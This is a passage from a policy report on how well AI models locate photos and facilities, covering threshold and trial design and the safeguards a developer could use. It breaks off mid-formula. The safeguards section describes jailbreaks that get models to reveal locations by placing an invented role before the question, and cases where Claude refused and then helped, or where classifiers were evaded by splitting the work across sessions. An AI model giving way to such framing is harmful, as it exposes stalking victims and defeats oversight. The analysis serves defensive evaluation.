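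Much of Raven's advantage over a chatbot for indoor photos probably comes from its collection of property pictures, because even a model that reasons well can't know what a stranger's laundry room looks like unless it has seen a picture of it. A developer that tests only the model alone could badly underestimate what a customer with such a collection could build. But a better model might add little for a stalker who has no such collection and can't easily assemble one. Airbnb says it has technical measures to limit automated copying, and Zillow's terms forbid it.

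### Was public map data useful to terrorists?

American officials faced a similar question about maps after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Federal agencies had begun removing geographic information from the internet in case terrorists used it. The government's mapping intelligence agency asked RAND, an American research organisation, whether the data posed a real risk, and RAND answered in *Mapping the Risks* (2004).

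Its researchers first modelled a range of attacks on infrastructure, military sites and cultural targets to work out what attackers would need to know. They then searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes, offices and initiatives that published geographic information. From these they picked the 629 datasets that looked most likely to contain something sensitive. They asked whether each would be useful to an attacker and whether the same information was available elsewhere, drawing on a sample of more than 300 sources outside the federal government.

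RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) reports that fewer than 6% of the datasets examined looked useful to terrorists. Fewer than 1% were both useful and unique, a total of four databases, which the report says agencies had already withdrawn. None was essential to an attack. Because the researchers deliberately looked for sensitive datasets, the proportion among all federal map data was probably even lower.

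RAND found that information for choosing and locating targets was abundant, but information for planning an attack, such as a plant's internal layout or current security arrangements, was scarce. Attackers were more likely to get planning information from visiting the site or from people who knew how such places worked. This weakens the case for worrying about facility identification, because a model that works out what a building is for mainly helps with choosing and locating targets, which was already easy. RAND made an exception for weak points that aren't obvious or widely known, such as a place where a major power grid or telephone network could fail.

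The Federal Geographic Data Committee, which coordinates map data across American agencies, used RAND's analysis in its *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005). Under these guidelines, an agency should protect data only if it would help someone choose or attack a target, isn't available from observation or open sources, and would do more harm to security than good to society if released. A police station's location fails the second test, for example, because the address is in the telephone directory and anyone can drive past the building.

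The guidelines also say that the existence of a facility and its general layout aren't sensitive. That would exclude most of what a model can read from a satellite image. But one of their questions is whether knowing a feature's "location and purpose" could compromise security, so a hidden purpose might still count as sensitive, even if the building is in plain view.

### When a model can combine the sources

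RAND explicitly left out new information that someone might create by combining sources. It accepted that an attacker could gain more from several pieces together than from each separately, but it judged datasets individually. That was reasonable in 2004, because the 629 datasets form 197,506 possible pairs and about 41 million groups of three, more than either RAND or a terrorist group could have examined.

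A model makes such a search much easier. Most combinations would still be useless, but an agent could try a great many in the hope of finding one that matters. A map of cables, a planning application and a company's annual report might each be harmless, but together reveal that an ordinary-looking building serves half a city. RAND made an exception for this kind of weak point.

The 2005 guidelines say that data made by combining other data "present special challenges". They advise whoever combines the data to assess the result and to consult the owners of any sensitive sources. An attacker won't follow this advice. The owners of the separate sources can't easily assess the result themselves, because none of them holds anything sensitive or knows which other data the attacker will use.

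RAND's question about uniqueness is still a good one, but it should apply to the conclusion as well as to each dataset. The test is whether the same attacker could have reached that conclusion without the model, given the time and effort he was willing to spend. He could have found a large dam on any map, but to find an unmarked exchange building he might have needed a network engineer or months of reading. RAND's reassurance is therefore strong for famous sites and weaker for obscure ones that matter.

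How much less is hard to say, because no published test measures how often agents find such weak points. The poor results of specialised systems on power facilities suggest that images alone won't reveal many. When datasets are easy to combine, it is also harder to protect a site by removing one of them, since a model may be able to reconstruct the missing information from several others.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

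If an attacker can download a model that is almost as good, a closed model's refusals won't hinder him much. But in 2025, open models were far behind closed ones at locating photographs. *From Pixels to Places* compared ten models and found that the closed ones generally reasoned better. In *Doxing via the Lens*, the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick located photographs to within 564 metres 38% as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

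By September 2026, Kimi K3 could place photos within 1 km of the right location 70% as often as the best closed model in Anthropic's photo test. The gap between open-weight and closed models has probably narrowed, but the two tests don't prove it because they used different photos and distances. Models scored similarly at locating people from their tweets, which Anthropic thinks suggests that the core abilities are now common across models. Open-weight models seem further behind at identifying industrial sites from satellite images.

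One round of tests isn't enough to properly work out how many months these gaps represent. A developer would have to run the same photos through successive open and closed models and measure how long open models took to match each closed one. These tests would be cheap and would give a much better idea of how long a safeguard on a closed model could delay an attacker.

In Anthropic's test, the best closed model led Kimi K3 by about seven photos in every hundred. A lead this small weakens the case for strict limits on closed models if the worry is a capable intelligence agency.

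The case is stronger for impulsive users, who may never look for another model. A large open-weight model may not run on a home computer, although hosting companies often sell access. The models these users could download are therefore a poor baseline for what they would actually have done. Tests of closed models also help forecast what open-weight ones will soon do. Anthropic says it will keep testing open-weight models as a "reality check" on how much safety developers can achieve by focusing only on closed ones.

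### Has anyone run a controlled trial?

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Image Geolocation* (Wazzan, MacNeil and Souvenir, 2024) appears to be the closest published trial. The researchers randomly assigned 60 people at a university to use either the search engine Bing or Bing Chat, a chatbot based on ChatGPT. Each person had two minutes to locate each of six Street View scenes and could score up to 5,000 points for each one. The researchers excluded five people who never used their assigned tool, which left 29 in the search group and 26 in the chatbot group.

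The search group did better, averaging 3,189 points to the chatbot group's 2,725. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.041), and excluding people for how they behaved after assignment may have made the groups less comparable. The rules also forbade image searches, so participants had to describe what they saw in words. Chatbot users reported trouble working out what to ask and sent about one query per scene, compared with two for the search group.

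Wazzan and colleagues therefore tell us little about a current model that can look at the picture itself. Their trial does show why testing the model alone isn't enough, since even a powerful tool can fail to help people who don't know how to use it. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (2025) used eight volunteers, including its authors, as a human baseline, but it too compares people against models. *A Decade of PhotoMappers* (2026), a study of volunteers who locate disaster photos, concludes that models should speed up the search while people resolve ambiguities. If that is how people will use models, researchers should test people and models together.

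### A trial that would measure uplift

There seems to be no published trial in which people locate photographs with and without a current multimodal model. One could work as follows.

The participants would be adults who can search the internet but have less than six months' experience of geolocation, the definition of a non-expert in *Doxing via the Lens*. Researchers would randomly assign them to one of three groups:

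- ordinary web search, reverse image search and maps, with AI answers blocked;
- the same tools plus the best open-weight model;
- the same tools plus the closed model under test, in a version that almost never refuses.

Comparing the closed-model group with the search-only group would measure the model's total uplift, and comparing it with the open-weight group would measure how much the closed model adds beyond a model anyone can download. Participants would use supplied computers that record their searches, because people in the search-only group might otherwise open a chatbot.

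Each participant would get ten unpublished photos, with 15 minutes for each. The photos would be drawn from a pool of several hundred, so that the result didn't depend on which ten were chosen. They would show ordinary streets and the surroundings of homes that were empty or whose occupants had agreed to take part. No participant would search for a real person who hadn't consented.

The main outcome would be the share of photos that people place within 1 km of the correct location. Researchers should also record how long people take and how confident they are, and count a confident wrong address as a separate harm.

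The number of participants depends on the smallest gain worth detecting. If p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it, the number of independent guesses needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The figure 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Some people are better at the task than others, so ten guesses by one person aren't independent. If the correlation between one person's guesses is 0.1, the trial needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many guesses. The table starts from 6%, the untrained people's score in *Doxing via the Lens*, although that score was for a smaller radius. The last row uses invented rates for the open-weight and closed models.

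| Success rates to tell apart | Independent guesses per group | People per group, ten photos each |
|---|---|---|
| 6% and 20% | 87 | 17 |
| 6% and 12% | 354 | 68 |
| 6% and 10% | 719 | 137 |
| 12% and 16% (open-weight and closed) | 1,178 | 224 |

A trial with 68 people in each of the three groups would take about 510 hours of participants' time. It could detect whether a model doubles an untrained person's success rate, but probably not a four-point difference between an open-weight model and a closed one. A trial sized for the final row would need 672 people across the three groups, and somewhat more if the researchers corrected for making two comparisons.

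Researchers could use the same three groups to test how well people identify facilities, with ordinary industrial sites in place of photos and the labels removed from the maps. Most of the sites should be irrelevant, so that the researchers can count false alarms. To study how much a model would help a state, they would recruit trained analysts and measure correct identifications per hour.

A null result would not rule out a substantial gain. If 68 people used the model, 68 did not, and both groups placed 6% of photos within 1 km, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would still include a gain of about 3.5 percentage points, more than half the success rate without the model. A developer should decide before the trial how large a gain it is willing to miss.

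## Where a threshold could be set

Measured uplift is the most relevant basis for a capability threshold, but a trial that takes hundreds of hours of volunteers' time is too slow to run on every new model. Developers would need quicker measures to decide when a trial is worth running, and each candidate measure corresponds to a slightly different harm.

### Distance

Median error would be a poor basis for a threshold, even though distance is the easiest thing to measure and the median is the most quoted summary of it. In Anthropic's photo test, Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 had almost equal medians but differed widely in how many photos they placed within 1 km. The median can also separate models that are about equally dangerous. If a developer had set its threshold at a median of 200 km, Opus 5, at 181 km, would have crossed it, while Kimi K3, at 385 km, would have fallen far short. Yet Opus 5 placed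 only 18.0% of photos within 1 km, barely more than Kimi K3's 16.7%. A guess that is 181 km off would not lead a stalker to the right town any more than one that is 385 km off.

*Doxing via the Lens* tried to improve on this with a score called GLARE, which combines the median error, the mean error and the share of photos a model answers. GLARE estimates how many bits of information the answers give about location, where each bit roughly halves the area left to search. By this score, GPT-4.1 (1,647) is slightly more of a threat than GPT-5 (1,634), and untrained people (1,310) are more of a threat than Llama 4 Maverick (1,219). Both rankings reverse if they are based on the share of photos placed within 564 metres. GPT-5 placed 17.4% of photos that closely and GPT-4.1 placed 13.8%, while Maverick placed 7.5% and the untrained people 6.0%. GLARE rewards answering often and avoiding large misses,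 which a model can do without finding the right street.

The share of photos a model places within a fixed distance tracks the harm better, but it depends heavily on which photos are used. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang and Cheng, 2025) reported that the best models of the time placed up to 49% of street-level images within 1 km. Mythos Preview, a much newer model, had half that rate in Anthropic's test. In *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview placed 40.2% of the test images within 500 metres. A threshold of "20% within 1 km" is therefore meaningful only if the developer specifies the photos it applies to. If the photos have to change, the developer can run an older model on the new set and adjust the threshold to match.

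Scoring can also make a model look more precise than it is. In *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), models named a place and software converted the name into coordinates. When the software couldn't find the building or neighbourhood, it used the centre of the city. One Paris site was 761 metres from that centre, so every answer no more specific than "Paris" counted as a success within 1 km, which inflated the site's score by 20.7 percentage points. Asking models for coordinates wouldn't fully solve this, because a model that recognises only Paris may well give the coordinates of the city centre. Test photos should mostly come from places well away from city centres.

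### Parity with experts

A threshold could be set at the level of human experts, because models that reach it weaken the protection that comes from analysts being scarce. Choosing those experts is difficult. *GeoAgent* (2026) recruited six undergraduates at KIIT University in India, who ranged from beginners to experienced GeoGuessr players. The strongest named the right country 46.8% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3.0 Flash easily beat that student. The champion-level players in GeoRC, however, slightly outperformed larger models. Although the two studies used different scenes, they suggest that a developer could claim or deny parity by choosing whom to recruit.

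Parity with trained imagery analysts is also a poor guide to where harm begins, because an agency short of analysts can gain a lot from a model that performs worse than they do. A model that matched trained analysts who have their usual tools would be a strong reason to act, but a developer that waited for one would probably act late.

### Accuracy when the model is confident

A less accurate model may be the greater danger to the people it locates if it reliably marks which of its answers are right. Suppose one model locates 25% of photos within 1 km but doesn't indicate which, while another locates only 5% but reliably marks them. From 10,000 photos, the first produces 2,500 correct locations mixed in with 7,500 wrong ones, while the second produces 500 that someone can act on immediately.

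A developer could measure the share of all photos that a model locates within 1 km and marks as confident, as long as at least 90% of its confident answers are correct. This would reflect the risk of harms in which someone acts on the model's answer without further checks, such as a raid on a house.

Models are often confident when they are wrong, which weakens this measure. Zhang and Wang asked five models whether a photo came from within 150 metres of a named place. When the models wrongly answered yes, their stated confidence was at least 0.8 in 83.8% of cases. The figure was 9.8% for Opus 5 and 100% for a small open-weight Qwen model, so developers would have to check each model separately. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) suggests that the problem is hard to train away. When the researchers varied the reasoning that came before an answer, the model's stated confidence often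 hardly changed, and this was at least as true of a model trained to report its confidence more accurately.

The measure is still useful, because users may have better ways to sort good guesses from bad ones. *GeoSearch* (2026), a system that adds reverse image search to geolocation, includes a step that filters out unreliable predictions, and its accuracy fell substantially without that step. A developer should test the best sorting method it can find, not only the number the model outputs. It should also be wary of a model that has learned to hedge, because training a model to express low confidence in every answer would bring it below the threshold without making it any worse at finding a house.

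### Cost and time per correct location

For mass surveillance, the natural measure is the cost of each correct location. This is (*a* + *v*)/*p*, where *a* is the price of asking the model about one photo, *v* is the cost of having a person check its guess, and *p* is the share of guesses that are right. Suppose the model costs five cents per photo and a person paid $30 an hour spends ten minutes on each check. If a guess within 1 km counts as right, then at the success rates in Anthropic's test, a correct location would cost about $51 with Sonnet 5, $30 with Kimi K3 and $21 with Mythos Preview.

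Checking accounts for 99% of that cost, so a cheaper model would barely reduce it. If a model as accurate as Mythos Preview could also reliably mark its correct answers, nobody would have to check the others, and the cost would fall from $21 to about $5.

A measure based only on the model's speed or price would miss this. Anthropic's timing of Mythos Preview on the account-linking test, for instance, gives the time per assessment, not per correct assessment. Cost has other drawbacks as a trigger. Prices fall after release, so a model could cross the threshold without changing. The formula is also of little use for stalkers, who don't pay for their own time, and it counts a wrong address only as wasted money.

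### Whole tasks and measured uplift

A whole-task test comes closer to what someone misusing a model would do. The model gets search tools, maps and a file of mixed material about a consenting or invented person, and has to work out where that person lives.

The file would usually contain some hint about the location, since people who search for someone tend to know something already. Zhang and Wang told models that a photo came from near a particular place, which was true but imprecise. When the picture had few readable clues, the models mostly repeated the hint, with a median error equal or close to the distance between the hint and the true location. If the hint is 800 metres from the true location, a model that copies it passes a 1 km threshold without inferring anything. Testers should therefore compare each result with the score from simply repeating the hint.

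Whole-task tests are also expensive, so they tend to be small. If a model solves 10 of 50 tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. If it solves 100 of 500, the plausible range is 17% to 24%. A failure may also be due more to badly chosen tools than to the model's lack of ability.

Measured uplift is most closely connected to harm by individuals. But because it depends on which rival tools are available, a model that would have crossed the threshold in March might not in June. Developers could avoid this by fixing the comparison tools in advance. They could also run a trial only occasionally, to learn which automated scores correspond to a worrying gain.

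### Ten photographs taken near one home

Thresholds for single photos may also understate the risk to someone who posts often. Suppose a woman has posted ten pictures taken within a few streets of her home, and someone asks a model to locate each one. If every guess has the same chance *p* of landing within 1 km and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one lands that close is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The table applies this formula to Anthropic's results. Its last column drops the assumption of independence and assumes instead that the model can recognise only 40% of neighbourhoods and never succeeds in the others.

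| | One photo | At least one of ten | At least two of ten | At least one of ten, if 60% of neighbourhoods are unrecognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 9.9% | 65% | 26% | 38% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 84% | 52% | 40% |
| Mythos Preview | 23.7% | 93% | 73% | 40% |

The figures that assume photos are independent are alarming, but almost certainly too high. Ten pictures from one neighbourhood share the same brick, street lamps and lack of landmarks, so a model that fails on one is likely to fail on the rest. Zhang and Wang treat several images of one site as near-duplicates for this reason. In the extreme case, the model would locate all ten or none, and ten photos would reveal no more than one. Anthropic's rates also come from Flickr photos, which show more sights and fewer cul-de-sacs than the photos people would take near home.

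However, the calculation treats each photo separately, while a model that sees all ten together can combine a bus number from one with a hillside from another. Nobody knows how much this would improve the model's accuracy, which is a good reason to include several photos per home in the test.

The three models are nearly equal in the last column because ten photos give even Sonnet 5 enough chances to identify any neighbourhood it can recognise. A better model probably recognises more neighbourhoods, so the real gap would be wider, though single-photo scores can't show by how much.

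The searcher also has to know which guess is right. In ten guesses, he would expect about two correct ones with Mythos Preview and only one with Sonnet 5. He might trust a location that two guesses agree on, so the table includes the chance of at least two successes. For Sonnet 5, this is well under half the chance of at least one. Agreement can also mislead him, because several guesses may pick the same wrong place if the street resembles one in another town.

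Asking a model to check the answer is of limited help. In Zhang and Wang's test, Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 93.5% of true claims about where a photo was taken, but it accepted 35.1% of false ones too. Opus 5 accepted only 13.1% of the false claims, but it rejected more than half of the true ones. None of the five models tested could reliably tell the right place from one 150 to 300 metres away.

### How many homes are in the circle?

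A developer might borrow one of two distances from American law. California's privacy law uses 564 metres. A Justice Department rule that restricts sales of Americans' data to hostile countries uses 1,000 metres. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the rule defines "precise geolocation data" as data that locates a person or device to within that distance. The number of homes within each distance of a point depends on how densely people live. The table uses round densities for illustration, and its last row uses Zhang and Wang's 150 metres.

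| Radius | Countryside (20 homes per km²) | Suburb (1,000 per km²) | Dense city (10,000 per km²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 63 | 3,140 | 31,400 |
| 564 m | 20 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 150 m | 1 | 71 | 707 |

In the countryside, a guess within 1 km may be enough to find a house. In a city, that radius can contain tens of thousands of homes, though a violent ex-husband could still learn which station his former wife uses. A threshold with a single radius will be too strict for some places and too lax for others. A developer could publish the success rate at all three distances and count a rural success at 1 km as equivalent to an urban one at 150 metres.

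The legal distances also need care, because lawmakers had phone data in mind. A phone record precise to 1,000 metres will nearly always place its owner within that distance of their actual location, while a model's guess is that close perhaps one time in four or five. A developer that adopts a legal radius still has to decide what success rate is too high, which neither law specifies.

### An illustrative two-level scheme

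A developer could combine the candidates by using measures that need few resources to decide when to look more closely, and more resource-intensive ones to decide when to require safeguards. No developer has adopted the levels in the illustrative scheme below, and the numbers are included only to show what a usable threshold would have to specify.

| | Personal location | Facilities |
|---|---|---|
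| **Level 1: closer study** | With tools, the model places at least 20% of photos from residential streets within 1 km, or at least 5% with a sorting method that is right nine times in ten | The model names the function of at least 80% of ordinary industrial sites with no map labels, and wrongly flags fewer than 1% of irrelevant sites |
| **What the developer does** | Runs a whole-task test and an uplift trial, and publishes the results | Runs a search test with rare targets, and asks infrastructure experts what an attacker could do with the answers |
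| **Level 2: required safeguards** | Non-experts with the model locate at least twice as many homes as non-experts with ordinary search tools | In a search where one site in 500 matters, the model finds most of those sites and at least half of its flags are correct |

The best current models may already be at Level 1 for personal location. Mythos Preview passed the 20% mark in Anthropic's test without any tools, although not on residential streets. That seems acceptable because Level 1 leads only to more research. Level 2 would restrict what ordinary users can do, so it depends on evidence about what people achieve with the model. Doubling is a convenient gain to use because a moderate-sized trial can detect it. A developer should also set a minimum absolute gain, since going from one home in a thousand to two would count as doubling.

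Facilities need their own column because false alarms matter much more when sensitive sites are rare. To reach Level 2 while finding 90% of sensitive sites, a model could wrongly flag at most about 0.2% of other sites. Existing benchmarks can't measure a rate that low.

A developer would also have to decide in advance how to treat sampling error. If a model places 18% of 1,000 independent photos within 1 km, its true rate could be as high as 20.4%, just over the Level 1 threshold. Photos from the same street aren't independent, and allowing for this made some of Zhang and Wang's standard errors 1.8 times as large. At Level 1, the developer could use the top of the range, because being wrong would mean doing an unnecessary study. At Level 2, using the top of the range would sometimes impose unnecessary restrictions, and using the bottom would sometimes leave people exposed. The developer would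 have to judge which of these errors is worse, and more statistics can't determine that because it depends on values.

### Which places count as sensitive?

A threshold could be stricter for some places, because revealing that someone was at a clinic is worse than revealing that she was at a beach. American regulators have had to define such places in cases against data brokers, which buy and sell location records from phones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s guidance *Protecting Consumers' Location Data* (2024) includes political demonstrations, schools and childcare, racial or ethnic organisations, shelters and military buildings. It says businesses should mostly not use or sell location data from such places. UC Davis' *Privacy in a Location Data-Driven Market* also lists medical facilities, religious organisations, prisons and union offices. The order the FTC (2024) proposed against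 the broker Mobilewalla covers data that reveals a person's private home.

These definitions change. In May 2026 the commission finalised a settlement with another broker, Kochava. Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026) notes that the settlement's definition leaves out union offices and places that mainly serve LGBTQ+ people, both of which earlier orders had named. *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls it the narrowest definition in this line of cases. The risk of exposing a union office did not fall between 2024 and 2026, so a developer that copied the latest order would be tying its threshold to changes in the regulator's leadership.

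Kochava refused to sign an earlier order in 2022 because the order didn't clearly define "sensitive location data", according to AdExchanger's *The FTC Bars Kochava From Selling Sensitive Data Without Consent*. The objection is fair for any threshold, because nobody can tell whether a model has crossed one that keeps changing. PPC Land's *FTC closes Kochava location data case with strict consent rules* reports that the settlement requires a review of the list of places at least every three months. That suits a broker that has to filter new data every day, but an AI developer would do better to write its own broad list, keep it fixed for each round of testing, and publish any changes between rounds.

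Regulators' lists also include exceptions that a capability test can't copy, because a test measures what the model can do for any user. The FTC's (2025) final order against Gravy Analytics, for example, allows sensitive location data to be used in limited circumstances involving national security or law enforcement.

The closest thing to a legal list of facilities is in the Justice Department's rule. It lists areas where phone location data could give a hostile country insight into government facilities, activities or staff. These areas may include military installations, places where people with national security jobs work, and sites that support intelligence, law enforcement or foreign policy.

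The list gives coordinates without names. Mayer Brown's *DOJ Data Security Program* (2025) describes how the law firm's lawyers asked an AI system to match the coordinates to publicly known facilities. The system took more than an hour to name all 736 areas. The lawyers checked a random sample and found it generally accurate, though the system sometimes confused neighbouring sites, and they couldn't confirm some of its answers from public sources.

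This shows how quickly AI can annotate a public list, but the list would make a bad test. The system mostly looked up known facilities rather than inferring their purpose. The areas are often larger than the sites and can include places open to the public, so a correct answer is hard to define. The Justice Department says the list is incomplete, and the CIA's headquarters is missing from it. The list covers only places in the United States and its territories, and it includes none of the privately owned exchange buildings or substations that an attacker might find most useful.

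The reasoning behind the list is more useful than its contents. The government has just published where these sites are, but the rule still protects them because data from inside could reveal what happens there and who works there. A facility test should likewise score what a model infers about a site beyond its location.

### What a sound test requires

A test first needs photographs that the people concerned have agreed to share. *Doxing via the Lens* used only its researchers' own pictures, with no identifiable bystanders, and their institution classed the work as not involving human subjects. That is reasonable for 500 pictures of California, but a test that covers many countries would need volunteers. Everyone in a volunteer's household should consent, and anyone who has been stalked should be left out. Volunteers should be able to withdraw later, because an address stays sensitive for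 as long as they live there. They should also know that testing a commercial model may mean sending their pictures to the company that runs it.

Photos used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold should stay unpublished. *Doxing via the Lens* put its photos online for other researchers, which makes its results easier to check, but any later model may have trained on them. A developer could publish a small practice set and keep the main set private, replacing part of the private set each year. For streets, Zhang and Wang suggest using their software to select a new set of public street-level images from after a given date, so the test can always be newer than the model's training data. This wouldn't work for photos taken inside or around people's homes.

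Testers should use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and they should also check whether it avoids answering without openly refusing. In Zhang and Wang's tests, 43.6% of responses named no building when the form let models leave parts blank, compared with only 1.6% when the form required a building. Testers should also allow several guesses, since a persistent person can check more than one address. In *Doxing via the Lens*, GPT-5's success rate within 564 metres rose from 17.4% to 22.0% when it could give three answers.

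Testers should run the same photos with and without tools. *Where on Earth?* (2025) found that web search and longer reasoning didn't always help when a picture had few clues. The developer should use the higher score, because someone misusing the model can turn the tools off. The same study found that models scored up to 42.7% higher in some regions than in others. Since a worldwide average can hide such differences, the threshold should apply to the model's score in the region where it does best.

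A control with the wrong picture takes little work and is worth including. When Zhang and Wang swapped in a photo from another continent, Claude Haiku 4.5 still accepted 18.1% of the claims about where the photo came from, which suggests the model was largely ignoring the picture.

Some items should never be included, even in a private test. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, lists domestic violence shelters among the places whose visitors Kochava's data exposed. Photographs of shelters with their coordinates would be dangerous if they leaked, and they would add little to the test, because an ordinary house can stand in for a shelter that occupies one. For facilities, developers can use steelworks and water plants and leave covert sites to government evaluators. Those evaluators could tell a developer whether its model had crossed the threshold without revealing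 the questions.

Developers who keep the test photos private can still publish the scores, the sample sizes, the instructions they gave the model and the way they collected the photos, but outsiders would have to trust results from pictures they can't see. An independent organisation could hold the photos and run the test, which would also stop a developer from training its model on them.

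## Which safeguards could work, and what they would cost

A developer that wants to stop people from misusing its model's location skills can change what the model answers, monitor how people use it, or limit full access to people it has checked. These measures also affect tourists, reporters and people sorting through old family albums. People can also edit location clues out of photos before posting them, and companies that publish maps, satellite images or pictures of homes can withhold some of them.

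### Refusing to answer

OpenAI said in 2025 that it trained its models to refuse requests for private information, and several companies' models turn down some location questions. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these refusals hold up in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 gave a usable answer only 29% of the time when asked directly for coordinates. It answered more often when asked for a street address and guided through the reasoning. When the researchers put an invented role and task before the question, a common way to get past refusals, both models answered every time.

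In a later test on DoxBench pictures of people at home, the same trick got GPT-5 to answer for 91% of the photos and Opus 4.5 for 83%. The models still refused some requests, but too few to protect anyone from a persistent user.

More than 94% of the refusals still described the clues to the location in detail and withheld only the answer. A user who learns which shop sign and style of street lamp matter can look them up.

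Refusals may also block the wrong people. *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's o3 named the right city for 46.9% of photos when asked a plain question, but for only 38.1% when prompted with a more elaborate two-step method. The paper attributes the difference largely to refusals, which means o3 refused more often when prompted with an expert's method than when asked the kind of question a jealous ex-boyfriend would type.

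A model that refused every location question would avoid that problem, but investigators and tourists would lose a useful tool.

### Naming the city instead of the street

A model could give a less precise answer instead of refusing. This would hinder investigators less, because models help them most with narrowing down the region, and they have to confirm the exact spot themselves anyway. A stalker who already knows which city a woman lives in would learn nothing new from an answer that named only the city.

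But if she has moved to another city to get away from him, the city's name is what he lacks. Naming a small village can be almost as bad as giving an address. A developer could use public census data to limit precision by population instead of distance, because the number of homes within a fixed radius varies so much. To leave 10,000 homes in the area, an answer could be precise to about 560 metres in a dense city with 10,000 homes per square kilometre, but only to 1.8 km in a suburb with 1,000 and 12.6 km in countryside with 20.

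The limit also has to apply across a whole conversation, since a user can ask which district the photo shows, then which street. In 2024, Ethan Mendes and colleagues studied this using 1,000 conversations in which people asked GPT-4V about photos. They labelled how much location detail each reply revealed, then tested whether other models could tell when a conversation had revealed too much. General-purpose models did about as well as specially trained ones at recognising that a country or city had been revealed. Recognising finer details, such as the name of a restaurant, seemed to require special training. This gap is serious because a restaurant's name can be as precise as an address.

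The model's explanation has to be vague too, or it will reveal the same clues as the refusals did. That hurts investigators, who need the reasons to check the answer. Developers also can't assume that models will choose a suitable level of detail without further training, since most models tested on VLM-GEOPRIVACY revealed too much when left to decide.

### Screening requests

A classifier is a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. In the summary of its targeting post, Anthropic mentions new classifiers right after discussing both surveillance and weapons. Its fuller description mentions classifiers only for requests related to weapons development, and its threat report adds high-yield explosives. For surveillance, Anthropic describes account bans, new ways to detect known operations and changes to its models' training, but no classifier for requests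 to locate or monitor people.

The weapons cases suggest how such a classifier might fail. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but some requests got through because the group hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions. In another case, a Russian buyer of restricted goods sent requests that each looked ordinary.

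The wording of a location request reveals little, so the classifier could check the picture for warning signs, such as a front door or a child's face. This would block some dangerous requests, but it would also stop a woman from finding out what her own photo gives away before she posts it.

Even an imperfect classifier can help if it pushes people towards weaker models. Anthropic found that a researcher planning risky bird flu experiments had used only its weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked that work. It judged that the weakest models had given mostly clerical help. The same approach would achieve less for photographs. A user whom Anthropic moved from Mythos Preview to Sonnet 5 could switch to Kimi K3, which locates more photos to within 1 km than Sonnet 5 does and has no classifier.

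### Watching accounts

Monitoring whole accounts can pick up repeated searches for one person, and it can also catch operations that refusals miss. Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in three linked cases involving Chinese security bodies. In one, Claude refused to produce a report on potential troublemakers, but after further prompting it named 10 private citizens for the authorities to control. In another, it complied over many sessions and nothing intervened. Claude also refused explicit requests from Iranian security units to profile people, but it often helped them build surveillance software.

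Anthropic eventually found all of these operations and banned the accounts, but a ban can come too late. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The ban stopped further design work but not the surveillance, because the finished system runs on local models.

Banned users can also come back. In a biology case, the operator of a platform for virologists regained access within days, and was soon using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The operator had also built the platform to use more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. A stalker could similarly switch to another company's app. Companies can make this harder by warning each other, as OpenAI did when it gave Anthropic a tip that helped uncover a political influence campaign in Kenya.

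A company can only notice that someone keeps asking about the same woman if it can recognise her in different pictures. The model could probably do this within one conversation. To do it across months of conversations, the company might have to store facial data about people who have never used its product, which would create a new privacy risk. The company would also have little to search if a customer has arranged for it to keep no data.

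Most flagged users would probably be innocent. Suppose 100 million people ask a chatbot location questions in a year, and 1,000 of them are stalkers. A monitor that catches 80% of the stalkers and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users would flag 800 stalkers and about 100,000 innocent people, including parents who upload many photos of their daughter. Banning them all automatically would be indefensible. Limiting them to city-level answers until someone reviews the account would do much less harm and still hinder stalkers.

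### Fuller access for vetted investigators

A developer that limits precision for the public could still give exact locations to reporters and human rights investigators. OpenAI does something similar in cyber security, giving approved defenders more of a model's abilities than ordinary users get. There seems to be no comparable programme for locating images. Graylark comes closest by selling GeoSpy only to businesses and governments, but this excludes many people who investigate governments.

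Deciding who qualifies would be difficult. A large newsroom can easily prove what it does, but a volunteer documenting killings in a country where such documentation is illegal may have no employer, no published work and good reason to hide her name. A hostile government can invent better credentials than hers. Anthropic describes an operation that copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation to create a front group and publish human rights reports. It links the operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. A vetting team that checked only the group's website and publications might have approved it.

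Approved accounts would also be worth stealing. In one of Anthropic's cyber cases, attackers used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks. Developers would therefore want to monitor vetted users closely, which may deter investigators who handle footage from witnesses in danger. Developers could compromise by vetting organisations, letting them vouch for local partners, and limiting how many images each account can submit.

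### Editing a photo before posting it

The person in a photo can sometimes alter the image before a stalker gives it to an AI model, though she can't control which model the stalker uses. Older methods add faint noise calculated to mislead AI models. GeoShield, from 2025, directs this noise at the features that reveal location.

Wang and colleagues use a diffusion model, the kind of AI that generates pictures, to redraw the photo with many small changes. At each step, GeoCLIP, the downloadable geolocation system, compares the picture with a false location. The method then adjusts the picture to reduce

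1 − sim(V(x), L(G′)) + penalties for visual damage

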